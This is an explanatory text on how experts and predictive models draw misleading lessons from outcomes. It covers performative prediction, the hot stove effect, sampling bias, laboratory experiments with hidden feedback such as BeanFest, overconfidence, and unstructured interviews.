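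Calibration does show that something has changed, since the original model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients for whom treatment made no difference. By their reasoning, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start acting on it has done nothing useful, so a hospital should not be reassured by its calibration. Poor calibration does not prove harm either, because the model would also become miscalibrated if it had led doctors to save lives.

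### Stable predictions and good ones

Retraining a miscalibrated model on the latest data, which is the natural response, can make its predictions correct while leaving the policy as harmful as before. The cancer centre would then predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, continue to deny them radiotherapy, and see 20% of them survive.

Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a concept that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. A performative prediction can also make itself false. If a navigation app sends everyone down the road it predicts will be fastest, the road fills up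 and is no longer the fastest.

Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model performatively stable if it predicts at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error of all possible models when each is scored on the data that would result from its own use.

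A forecast that matches the outcome it produces may not have the lowest error. Suppose a biased coin would land heads 60% of the time if a forecaster predicted 50%, and each percentage point she adds to her prediction raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. If she predicts 60%, she sees 62.5% heads. She updates to 62.5%, sees slightly more than 63%, and eventually settles at a stable forecast of 63.3%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. But a forecast of 70% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. The exaggerated forecast moves the coin further from 50–50, which makes it easier to predict, and this more than makes up for overstating the chance.

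In general, let the coin's chance of heads be 1/2 + *μ* + *εθ* when the forecaster predicts 1/2 + *θ*. The stable forecast has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). Here *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.25. The two forecasts are equal only when the prediction has no influence on the coin (*ε* = 0).

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining converges to a stable model if outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress that neither property implies the other in general. They add that stability is much easier to check because you need only the data that the model itself has produced, whereas to establish optimality you need to know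 what would have happened under every other model.

An expert learning from experience is in the same position. The waiter's forecast of 70% for the customers he favours and 40% for the rest comes true every night, so it is stable. If he swapped the two groups and served them accordingly, the new forecast would also come true. Years of outcomes can confirm whichever forecast he uses without showing him that a different one would have done just as well.

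Even an optimal model may be bad for the people it makes predictions about, because "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. After the cancer centre retrains its model, the average squared error is 0.20, down from 0.24 when the centre treated everyone. The error fell because early death became more certain for half of the patients.

### Tests that separate prediction from treatment

Crossed assignment is the most direct test when the expert controls the treatment. The employer who hired all 100 applicants could draw lots for the best mentors, separately among his 20 favourites and the other 80. He could then compare favourites with others who had the same kind of mentor to see whether he can judge people, and compare people with and without the best mentors within each group to see what mentoring does. He has to draw lots because if he chose which of the others deserved a good mentor,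 his judgment would influence the treatment again.

Hospitals would not withdraw life support at random, but they can randomise access to the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which care-givers can use the model and compare their patients' average outcomes. At the cancer centre, this would show 40% survival with the model and 50% without it. Detecting that difference would take roughly 390 patients in each arm, and more in practice because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The trial tests whether using the model helps patients, not whether its predictions are accurate.

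Cutoff comparisons require only a scored list and a fixed threshold, so auditors can often make them from old records without an experiment. Suppose a grant has a cutoff of 70, and 40% of applicants who scored in the 60s later succeeded, compared with 60% of those in the 70s. If the success rate is flat within each band and jumps at the cutoff, the whole difference comes from receiving the grant. If the rate rises steadily through both bands with no jump, the scores predict success and the grant makes no difference. The method fails if panel members can raise a favoured applicant's score to meet the cutoff. It also measures the grant's effect only near the cutoff, and the effect may be larger or smaller for the strongest applicants.

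Often the easiest test is to hide the prediction from whoever handles the case. An interviewer can write down ratings for all new employees and keep the ratings from their managers until the year's results are in. Similarly, a hospital can run a model for several months without showing its output to doctors. Rosenthal and Jacobson did the reverse when they isolated the effect of expectations by giving teachers predictions with no validity.

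Hiding predictions works only if the people giving the treatment don't reach the same predictions on their own. A manager may like the same confident manner that impressed the interviewer, and a doctor may give up on a patient because of the same signs the model uses. The hidden predictions are then still partly self-fulfilling. The physician who felt his patients' tongues for signs of typhoid would have needed to write down his hunches and have a colleague with washed hands examine the patients.

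## How avoiding an option preserves a wrong belief about it

An employer whose hires mostly do well may overrate his own judgment. He may also underrate the applicants he avoids, and if he is wrong about them, he will not see the results that would correct him. Psychologists who study this second error look first at which outcomes a person sees, then at how the person reasons about them.

### Taking a sample at face value

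The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples!* (2000) that people cannot directly observe most of what they want to know, so they have to infer it from samples drawn from the world or from their own memories. These samples tend to be biased because people draw on whatever is nearby, salient or already the focus of their attention. He also claimed that people lack the ability to understand how a sample arose and correct for it.

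Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A doctor wants to know how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill, so she looks through the files of 50 ill patients and 50 healthy ones. She finds 45 positive results, 40 of them from ill patients, and concludes that the chance is 89%. Among all patients who test positive, only about 7% are ill. Her counting and arithmetic are correct, but her estimate is too high because half of the patients in her files were ill, compared with 1% of patients in general.

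Fiedler and Peter Juslin call someone like this doctor a "naïve intuitive statistician". In the opening chapter of *Information Sampling and Adaptive Cognition*, they complain that researchers who find a bias in judgment usually look for the fault in the person's thinking and don't question the information the person received. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell likewise argue in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making* that health experts estimating risks, teachers evaluating students and judges assessing guilt can all reach distorted conclusions without any distortion in memory or reasoning.

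The doctor formed her opinion after her sample was complete, but an employer's sample grows over the years, and the opinion he forms from early outcomes affects which outcomes he sees next.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this remark. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not. They therefore retry an option they overestimate and find out that it is worse than they thought, but they avoid an option they underestimate, so the mistake persists. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review, gives the example of restaurants, where people return to those they liked and avoid those that served them a poor meal.

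Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. Each learner tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first try paid +1. Each learner then believes the option is worth the average of their payoffs.

| Outcomes | Share of learners | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then stops | 1/2 | −1 |
| Gain, then loss | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gain, then gain | 1/4 | +1 |

The average belief is −0.25, although the payoffs themselves are not biased. A thousand learners would make about 1,500 tries between them, with 750 gains and 750 losses, so pooling all the tries would give the right answer. The bias appears when each learner forms a separate belief, because the learners with the worst results also made the fewest tries.

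Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.) For any one option,

bias = −Cov(average payoff, number of tries) / expected number of tries

In the example, the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.375/1.5 = −0.25. If the number of tries doesn't depend on the results, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

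Giving these learners more chances makes the problem worse. If they had unlimited chances and quit once their average fell below zero, all of them would eventually quit with negative beliefs, which would average about −0.57.

Denrell and March argued that this process makes people look averse to risk even if they don't dislike it. For example, a safe option might always pay 0, while a risky one pays +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise. The risky option is better, with a true value of 0.2. But 40% of learners give it up after the first try, and learners' average estimate of its value is −0.04, slightly below the value of the safe option. A similar bias affects new activities, because people tend to do them badly at first and may stop before practice helps.

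According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when people adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember their results less reliably. A learner who always tries an option twice, whatever the first result, has no bias, but also repeats options that really are bad. If an option pays +1 only 20% of the time, always trying it twice lowers the total payoff by an average of 0.48 compared with stopping after a loss.

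### Impressions of people

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applied the same reasoning to the impressions people form of each other. People usually see more of those they like, so a bad first impression is more stable than a good one. Someone who has to keep meeting a person is more likely to change a bad first impression, so how often people have to meet can affect how much they like each other.

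Suppose two colleagues are equally pleasant, and each makes a good impression in half of all meetings. One works in the same office, so you meet her twice whatever happens. The other works in another building, and you meet her a second time only if the first meeting went well. If you score good meetings +1 and bad ones −1, and judge each colleague by her average, you have a 44% chance of preferring the colleague in your office and a 25% chance of preferring the other one. The rest of the time you like them equally.

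Denrell suggested that selective contact could explain why people think worse of outsiders than of their own group, why they prefer those who live or work nearby, and why performance evaluations differ systematically. A manager who avoids an employee after one poor piece of work will have little other evidence at the annual review. In the model, selective contact is enough to produce such patterns, but it may not be their usual cause, since people may also dislike outsiders they have never met.

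Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, the finance researchers Dittmar and Duchin found that chief executives and finance officers took on less debt and invested less if they had previously worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. This fits the hot stove effect, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt, or cautious firms may prefer to hire them.

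### Trying an option less often

Few real employers refuse to hire from a whole university. They may prefer graduates of university A but hire some from B when too few from A accept. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when a bad impression only makes people try the option less often.

In his example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two tries average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, it is −2/3, because one new result dilutes the unlucky start much less. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the average belief across all learners is −0.14, and about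 59% of learners end up with a negative belief.

Denrell proved that the average is too low for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, provided that a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The same holds for learners who give more weight to recent results. If a worse first impression leads to a larger second sample, the average is too high. For example, a hospital that inspects a ward more often after a poor first result, and then averages all the inspections, will on average rate its wards too highly.

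The bias disappears in the long run if people keep sampling the option, even if they do so less often. An employer who hires two graduates a year from B will eventually judge them accurately, though it may take decades.

### What happens to a learner who makes no mistakes

The learners described so far give one result as much weight as ten. A Bayesian learner instead starts from a prior, which is what she knows about options of this kind before trying this one, and relies on it less as she gets more results.

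Suppose half of all options are good and yield +1 three-quarters of the time, and half are bad and yield +1 one-quarter of the time. Every other outcome is −1, so their true values are 0.5 and −0.5, and the prior mean is 0. A Bayesian knows all this, but she stops trying an option after a loss and tries it once more after a win.

| Outcomes | Share of learners | Plain average | Bayesian belief | Chance that the option is good |
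|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, then stops | 50% | −1 | −0.25 | 25% |
| Gain, then loss | 19% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Gain, then gain | 31% | +1 | +0.40 | 90% |

The Bayesian beliefs average exactly 0, so there is no overall bias, but half of the learners have a negative belief and fewer than a third have a positive one. The average is still 0 because the positive beliefs are based on more evidence and are therefore further from zero. A quarter of the learners who stopped, or one in eight of all learners, have abandoned a good option and will not find out unless something makes them try it again.

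Denrell proved that Bayesians' final beliefs average out to the prior mean across all learners and options, whatever rule they use to decide how many more results to collect. A Bayesian who expected further evidence to lower her estimate would already have lowered it. Denrell also proved that more than half of the learners end up below the prior mean if the prior and the payoffs both follow bell curves and a higher first belief always leads to a larger second sample. In simulations for a longer version of the paper (Denrell, 2024), where learners again took either ten more results or one, this share was 53.4% when the results varied as much as the options themselves and 57.7% when the results were much noisier.

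When Denrell says these learners underestimate, he is comparing their beliefs with the average of all options, not with the true value of the option each learner tried. A Bayesian learner in his model underestimates that true value exactly half the time, because her estimate is the midpoint of the bell curve that describes the values she still considers possible.

A learner whose beliefs are unbiased on average across all options can still be biased about a particular one. In one of Denrell's examples, an option has a true value of 5, the prior mean is 0, and the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1. After one result, the average Bayesian belief about this option is only 2.5. That belief is correct given what the learner knows, but if she soon stops trying an exceptionally good option, her estimate of it will, on average, stay too low.

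### How one person can be both overconfident and too pessimistic

The hot stove effect is compatible with Einhorn and Hogarth's argument that outcomes tend to make judges overconfident. The same person can be too confident in the rule they use to select cases, as Einhorn and Hogarth described, and also undervalue the options they avoid, as Denrell and March described.

Suppose that 80% of the graduates of two universities would do well at a firm, and an employer hires one from each. The graduate of A does well and the graduate of B does badly, which will happen to 16% of employers. From then on he hires only from A. About 40 of his next 50 hires do well, so he becomes more confident in his rule, and he never revises his low opinion of B. The rule has no validity, because graduates of B would have done just as well. (Another 16% of employers will make the same mistake with the universities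 reversed.)

The two effects could also influence who stays in a profession and who leaves. A recruiter whose first few hires fail may quit with too low an opinion of her judgment, while one whose first few succeed by luck may stay with too high an opinion of hers.

### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

People tend to undervalue options they have dropped and overvalue the one they finally choose. The second error is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

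Both biases can appear in the same data. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) analyses a small example that can also be described as a medical trial. Doctors give one patient treatment A and another treatment B, then give a third patient whichever did better, or A if they tie. Suppose each treatment works half the time. The table shows the average success rate that doctors would record in each case.

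| First patient on A | First patient on B | Third patient gets | A's recorded rate | B's recorded rate | Rate of the better-looking treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Success | Failure | A | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Failure | Success | B | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Failure | Failure | A | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| **Average of the four cases** | | | **44%** | **44%** | **69%** |

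Someone who decided in advance to look only at A, or only at B, would on average underestimate it. But someone who waits for the results and reports the treatment that looks better will on average overestimate it by 19 percentage points. Shin and colleagues proved that these biases have opposite signs in general, so the net effect can be an overestimate or an underestimate. They also describe a third bias, which comes from stopping when the results look good. If a treatment works 20% of the time and doctors keep testing it until the first success, the success rate they record will average 40%.

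The curse gets stronger with the number of options and the amount of noise. If 10 applicants are equally good and their interview ratings differ only by chance, the top rating will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With 100 applicants it will be about 2.5. When judgments and performance are jointly normal and the validity is 0.3, applicants rated two standard deviations above average will perform 0.6 standard deviations above average. An employer who expects them to perform as well as he rated them will be disappointed, even though they are better than the average applicant.

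If all the ratings are equally reliable, the applicant with the highest rating is still the best bet, so such disappointment isn't always a sign of a bad choice. The curse should worry a chooser who is about to pay a price based on the estimate, such as a bid or a high starting salary, or who knows some of the options better than others. Suppose an outsider has a rating of 2.0 from an interview with a validity of 0.3, and an internal candidate has a rating of 1.0 from years of work, with a validity of 0.8. Multiplying each rating by its validity gives forecasts of 0.6 for the outsider and 0.8 for the internal candidate, who is therefore the better choice.

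A Bayesian who has moved her estimates towards a correct prior does not suffer from the curse. An employer can make a similar adjustment by writing down a forecast for each new employee and comparing it with the result. He can find out that his forecasts were too high for the people he hired without seeing outcomes for anyone he rejected.

### How much of the error comes from reasoning

People can come to hold unfair beliefs without prejudice or wishful thinking, as the sampling accounts explain, but their reasoning may still be unsound. After a single loss, the learner who takes plain averages believes the option is worth −1, while the Bayesian believes it is worth −0.25. Both saw the same loss, so the difference comes from how they reason from it.

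To avoid this mistake, the Bayesian needs to know the prior and how many results she has. She doesn't have to adjust separately for stopping after a loss, because her decision to stop depended only on results she has already counted.

The doctor with 100 files has to know how they were chosen, because the files alone don't show that fewer than half of all patients are ill. If she knows that they were chosen to include equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and that the disease affects 1% of patients, she can reweight the counts and get the right answer of 7%. If she knows both facts and still says 89%, part of the reason is that she neglected how the files were sampled. In laboratory experiments, some people correct fully for this kind of selection, but many ignore what they haven't seen.

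Le Mens and Denrell, in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), showed that systematic errors can arise even when people process information perfectly and know how their sample arose. The people in their model care about the outcomes they get while they learn, which makes their search "interested". A diner, for example, has to eat the meal as well as judge the restaurant. Rational people searching this way can come to favour options whose outcomes are easier to see, which can look like a bias towards their own group or towards whatever is popular.

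This defence justifies the direction of people's beliefs better than their confidence in them. A rational learner who gives up after one loss knows that the option still has a 25% chance of being good. Likewise, an employer who has hired one graduate from B who performed poorly could reasonably prefer A, but he has no grounds to be sure that B's graduates are worse. Remembering that he has seen only one of them should make him less certain, but he would have to hire more of them to learn how they perform.

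## What people learn when experiments hide the outcomes of rejected cases

An employer who never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed could, in theory, stay wrong about them for years. Psychologists can test this in the laboratory, where they know every outcome and decide which ones participants see. If hidden outcomes damage judgment, people who see results only for the cases they accept should make worse decisions than people who see the results for all cases.

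Nearly all models of learning assumed that feedback was complete and representative. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when it is selective and biased, and found that it did not impair people's performance. Even in a simple task, people reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just recording the outcomes they had seen.

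### How people fill in missing outcomes

When people don't see an outcome, they store the one they think most likely. The researchers called this constructivist coding. For example, an employer who turns down an applicant because he expects her to fail will remember her as having failed.

Three follow-up experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) supported this explanation. Sometimes people saw an outcome depending on their own decisions, as employers do, and sometimes depending on the outcome itself, like a doctor who hears from patients only when a treatment fails. The researchers tested competing explanations with the generalized context model, in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. If people store nothing when feedback is missing, only cases with known outcomes should influence their later judgments, but if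 they store guessed outcomes, the other cases should influence them too.

Filling in unseen outcomes can help or hurt, depending on the guess. The employer hired 20 of 100 applicants and saw 16 of them do well. Suppose he expected everyone he rejected to fail, and so remembers 80 failures he never saw. The table compares that memory with two ways the rejected applicants might actually have performed.

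| | Hires only | Hires plus 80 imagined failures | Truth if 4 of the 80 would have done well | Truth if 64 of the 80 would have done well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who do well | 80% | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| Validity of his judgment | unknown | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 |

If only 4 of the rejected applicants would have done well, his memory is nearly right, and certainly better than assuming that applicants in general do as well as the people he hired. But if 64 would have done well, he remembers being an excellent judge when his judgment has no validity. He would have had a more accurate idea of the applicants if he had forgotten the rejected ones.

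Filling in also makes a wrong belief harder to correct. Suppose he later hires someone he would normally reject, and she does well. If he had left the missing outcomes blank, she would be his only evidence about such people, and a good reason to try another. Added to 80 remembered failures, she is one success in 81. (This assumes that he trusts an imagined outcome as much as a real one.)

The outcomes an employer imagines for the applicants he rejected depend on his beliefs about them, not on the rejection itself. If he turned people away only because he had 20 jobs to fill, he may think that most of them would have done well, and remember them that way.

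### Beans that players refused to eat

Overall performance can stay the same while people make different mistakes. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) showed this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* with a computer game called BeanFest. In the game, 88 students tried to survive on a planet where the only food was beans. Eating a good bean gave a player ten units of energy, eating a bad one took away ten, and every turn used one. Players who refused a bean did not find out what it would have done.

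The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, but no simple rule such as "avoid speckles" separated good from bad. Players saw 36 beans three times each, then classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50%.

If good and bad beans are equally common, these figures mean that 73% of the beans players called good were good. A player who looked only at those beans would think she was doing quite well. But 34% of the beans they called bad were also good, and she would keep refusing such beans.

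In a second experiment, with 208 students, the researchers replaced energy with points and showed some players what each bean they refused would have done. For these players, the gap in accuracy between good and bad beans disappeared, but their overall accuracy was not noticeably better than that of players who saw only the results of their own choices.

This result helps reconcile BeanFest with the finding of Elwin and colleagues. An experimenter who measures only overall performance can find that hidden outcomes do no harm, even if people consistently underrate what they avoid. Whether this underrating matters in practice depends on how much harm each mistake does. A firm with plenty of good applicants may lose little by rejecting some of them, though the people it rejects may lose a lot.

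Fazio and colleagues argued that the gap arose for the same reason as the hot stove effect, because players could correct a false belief only about beans they were willing to eat. They tested this by giving 75 students a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes recommended these beans and others warned against them, and either kind could be false.

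Students given a false recommendation ate the beans at first, but by the fourth encounter they were avoiding them as often as students given an accurate warning. Students given a false warning mostly kept avoiding the beans through all 15 encounters, and in the final test they did much worse on these beans than any other group. Among students for whom the beans were good, accuracy correlated .89 with the number of times they had eaten them.

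The warning had to be convincing to produce the pattern. In an earlier experiment with a milder suggestion, only about half of the players acted on it, and only those players showed the pattern.

Players who accept more cases have more chances to correct their mistakes. In another version, with 137 students, good beans earned ten points and bad ones lost two, or good beans earned two and bad ones lost ten. Players accepted 73% of beans when bad ones lost two points and 63% when they lost ten, and the gap in learning was smaller when they lost two.

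These results don't show whether players imagined outcomes for the beans they refused. A player who stored nothing about a refused bean would keep her opinion that it was bad, while one who imagined a bad outcome would probably become more confident in that opinion. The test couldn't distinguish between them because it recorded only whether players called a bean good or bad.

### Gains, losses and frequent success

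The BeanFest players could both gain and lose. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked whether false beliefs last longer when people are trying to win something or trying not to lose it. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. Three-quarters of the balls in each bag were one colour.

The researchers first created a false belief that the bags differed. In 16 opening draws, the computer took 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, with the same mix of colours from each. People tend to associate the bag they see more often with the colour they see more often, and on average these participants did. They then made 84 draws of their own for money. In one experiment, with 300 people, one colour won ten points and the other won nothing. In the other, with 301 people, one colour lost ten points and the other lost nothing.

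In each experiment, the better outcome was common for one group and rare for another. The last two columns show the difference participants thought there was between the bags, in percentage points, when the true difference was zero.

| Possible outcomes | Better outcome comes up | Believed difference before free draws | Believed difference after free draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or nothing | 75% of the time | 10 | 4 |
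| Gain or nothing | 25% of the time | 13 | 2 |
| Loss or nothing | 75% of the time | 9 | 7 |
| Loss or nothing | 25% of the time | 14 | 1 |

At the end, only the 7-point difference, among people who could lose money but rarely did, was still statistically significant. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that when an expected loss doesn't come, people credit their own choice. For example, someone who fears being robbed and always walks home by the same street may credit that street for her safety, even though the other streets are just as safe.

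The evidence that losses are special is weak, though. In the two groups where the better outcome was common, final beliefs differ by only 3 or 4 points. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also ran the two experiments separately and advise caution in comparing them. By the last draws, even the choices of people facing losses had become hard to distinguish from chance, although their beliefs had not recovered.

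How often things go well may matter more. Among people facing losses, the false belief lasted significantly longer when losses were rare. An earlier experiment by Harris and colleagues, which mixed gains and losses, also found a lasting bias when good outcomes were frequent but not when they were infrequent. People who usually succeed have little reason to try anything else. The same applies to an employer with an 80% hit rate, whether he sees his job as finding good people or avoiding bad ones.

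### Slow learning when nothing is hidden

BeanFest players showed a negative bias even when they had seen the outcome of every bean during the game. They tended to call a new bean bad if it was equally similar to a good bean and a bad one.

People can also be slow to notice that an option is improving, even when they can see its outcomes. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, recruited 525 people online to choose between two buttons 100 times. The safe button always gave 250 points, and the risky one gave either 500 or nothing. The chance of getting 500 rose by one percentage point each turn for one group, from 1% to 100%, fell from 100% to 1% for another, and stayed at 50% for a third. Some people saw only the points from the button they chose, and others saw the points from both.

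Halfway through, the better button became the worse one. The table shows how often people chose the better button after that.

| | Risky button improves | Risky button gets worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only the chosen payoff | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| See both payoffs | 52% | 64% | 12 points |

Showing both payoffs closed only about half of the gap, which suggests that missing outcomes were not the only problem. People who could watch the risky button improve still chose it less than half the time until about turn 75.

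People adapted slowly partly because they gave too much weight to old outcomes. Someone who took a plain average of everything she had seen would not switch buttons until the very end. But she would be equally slow whether the odds were improving or getting worse, so this can't explain why people were slower to notice an improvement. The researchers fitted models of memory to each person's choices and found that people who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better, whichever way the odds were moving.

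An employer could therefore have a complete record of a university's past graduates and still be wrong about its current ones. If the university has improved, ten years of accurate results may discourage him from hiring its graduates.

### Why complete feedback may not cure overconfidence

Most of these experiments measured what people chose or believed, not how sure they were. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, measured confidence directly, in a task where the judge's decisions did not hide any outcomes.

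Researchers asked 114 students to imagine they were lawyers assessing possible jurors and to predict whether each juror thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The students knew each juror's age, political party, drinking habits, attendance at religious services and views on premarital sex. The "jurors" were real people who had answered a national survey, so the researchers had the correct answers. Some students learned the answer after each of the first 120 cases. All the students then judged 60 more cases without feedback.

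Telling students the answers to 120 cases made almost no difference to their accuracy or confidence. Among students working without help, those who had received this feedback were right 62% of the time and 75% confident on average, compared with 61% and 76% for those who had not. Sieck and Arkes also let some students consult a statistical equation, which was right in 74% of cases it had not been fitted to. These students improved slightly, but they would have done better by following the equation every time. Those who had also received feedback looked at its predictions in only 30% of cases.

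Feedback did lower students' confidence when they looked back at the whole task. Sieck and Arkes asked those with access to the equation how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Students without feedback said 61% of the time, and students with feedback said 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. So even after seeing the results of 120 judgments, students thought they had been right in these disagreements about twice as often as they were. Their lower opinion of their overall record did not make them less confident about individual cases.

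Kahneman likewise stayed confident in his assessments of Israeli officer candidates after learning that the assessments had almost no validity. The student experiment makes it less surprising that someone could know his record was poor and still feel sure about the person in front of him, although knowing a validity figure differs from seeing the outcome of every case.

One explanation is that a single outcome is poor evidence of how good a judgment was. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* suggests this is one reason gamblers learned so little from outcomes. With odds of 60 to 40, a bad choice often pays off. The gamblers learned quickly when the feedback showed whether the choice itself was a mistake. That study was about the quality of choices, not confidence, but a juror who happens to fit a poor rule could mislead a student in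 the same way.

In earlier work, Sieck had also proposed that people judge a case from the first few similar ones that come to mind. A longer record would then have little effect on confidence, because each judgment still uses a small sample. Suppose 60% of jurors of a certain kind say yes, and a student recalls three of them at random. All three will have given the same answer 28% of the time. If she then feels certain that the next juror will answer the same way, she will be right only about 55% of the time, however many jurors she has seen.

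### Which feedback helped

Sieck and Arkes next tried telling people about their overconfidence. They paid 148 students and university employees to do the same task with feedback on every case in the first round. After that round, some saw a graph comparing their average confidence with the percentage they got right. During the first round, the researchers also periodically asked some people whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Neither method reduced overconfidence in the second round, although people who were asked about their disagreements consulted the equation more.

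In a third experiment, with 75 students, the researchers made the graph harder to ignore. Students had to recall their average confidence and their percentage correct, and state how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could not continue until they had answered correctly. This reduced overconfidence from 10 percentage points to 6.

However, students' confidence stayed at 74%, while their accuracy rose from 64% to 68% because they used the equation more. They looked at it in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for students who had not answered the questions. In a separate check without the equation, the same exercise lowered average confidence from about 75% to 71%. Accuracy was about 57%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

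Other training has worked better. Sieck and Arkes cite experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which one session of 200 judgments, followed by intensive feedback, improved people's calibration, though further sessions added little. They also cite Keren, who found that expert bridge players were extremely well calibrated about whether they would make their contracts, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players get a clear result after every hand, but the students judging jurors also got clear results. The experts had far more practice in a highly structured game, and people with good judgment about their chances may also be more likely to become experts.

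### From student experiments to professional work

Professionals often begin with beliefs learned from colleagues. If these are roughly right, filling in missing outcomes may do little harm. But if a senior recruiter wrongly tells a new one that a certain kind of applicant never works out, the new recruiter is like a student falsely warned about round beans. She can pass the warning on in good faith, with years of experience that seem to support it.

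A professional may also accept a far smaller share of cases than a student in an experiment. BeanFest players ate more than half of the beans, and in the first round they ate them with little discrimination. The employer accepts 20% of his applicants, so if he fills in every missing outcome, four-fifths of the results he remembers are guesses. The experiments probably understate how long a wrong belief can last when so few cases are accepted.

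The laboratory tasks were easier in other ways too. A BeanFest player saw the result immediately, and it stayed on the screen for five seconds. The same bean always had the same effect, and eating it did not change whether it was good. Employers, by contrast, may wait a year for a result, similar applicants can perform differently, and good mentoring can make a poor choice succeed.

On the other hand, professionals have years to learn and can ask what happened to people they turned away. They also have more at stake than students playing for points, though stronger incentives don't necessarily help. Sieck and Arkes cite an experiment in which more motivated participants relied less on a statistical aid. They also describe an emergency room that required physicians to use a highly accurate formula for detecting acute heart disease. Once its use became optional, physicians used it for only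 2.8% of patients. This looks like the students' neglect of the equation, but nobody measured the physicians' confidence, and they may simply have found the formula inconvenient.

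## Judging the track record of interviewers and admissions officers

Many employers and admissions officers rely on unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they think useful and may ask each applicant different questions. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, cite surveys suggesting that human resource executives trust this method more than others, even when they know that research favours structured assessment. Ignorance of the research therefore can't fully explain their confidence, and Dana and colleagues looked for a cause in the interview itself.

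### Interviews with random answers

Researchers paid 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, major, year and courses. Before the interviewers made their predictions, the researchers also gave them the student's GPA from earlier semesters and told them it was the best statistical predictor available.

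Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Half of this second group got honest answers throughout. For the other half, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers after a break midway through. The interviewee looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question and said yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. Some of the interviewees had worried that they would be unable to keep these conversations going, but all of them managed to.

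Interviewers who got random answers found the interview at least as useful as the others did. They gave an average rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 4 when asked whether it had given them valuable information for their prediction. The average was 3.00 for interviewers who got honest answers to two-choice questions and 3.12 for those who had a free conversation. These differences could easily be due to chance.

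In a second study, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one, and this time the answers in the random interviews were random throughout. The students' ratings again hardly differed between honest and random interviews. The researchers then told them that half of the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 students who had watched a random interview, 19 thought the answers were honest.

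The table shows how well each kind of prediction correlated with the grades students went on to get.

| Prediction based on | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPA alone | .65 | .37 |
| Participants' judgment without an interview | .61 | .26 |
| Participants' judgment after an interview | .31 | .28 |

In the first study, people predicted much better when they had not met the student. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information. In the second study, the interview made almost no difference.

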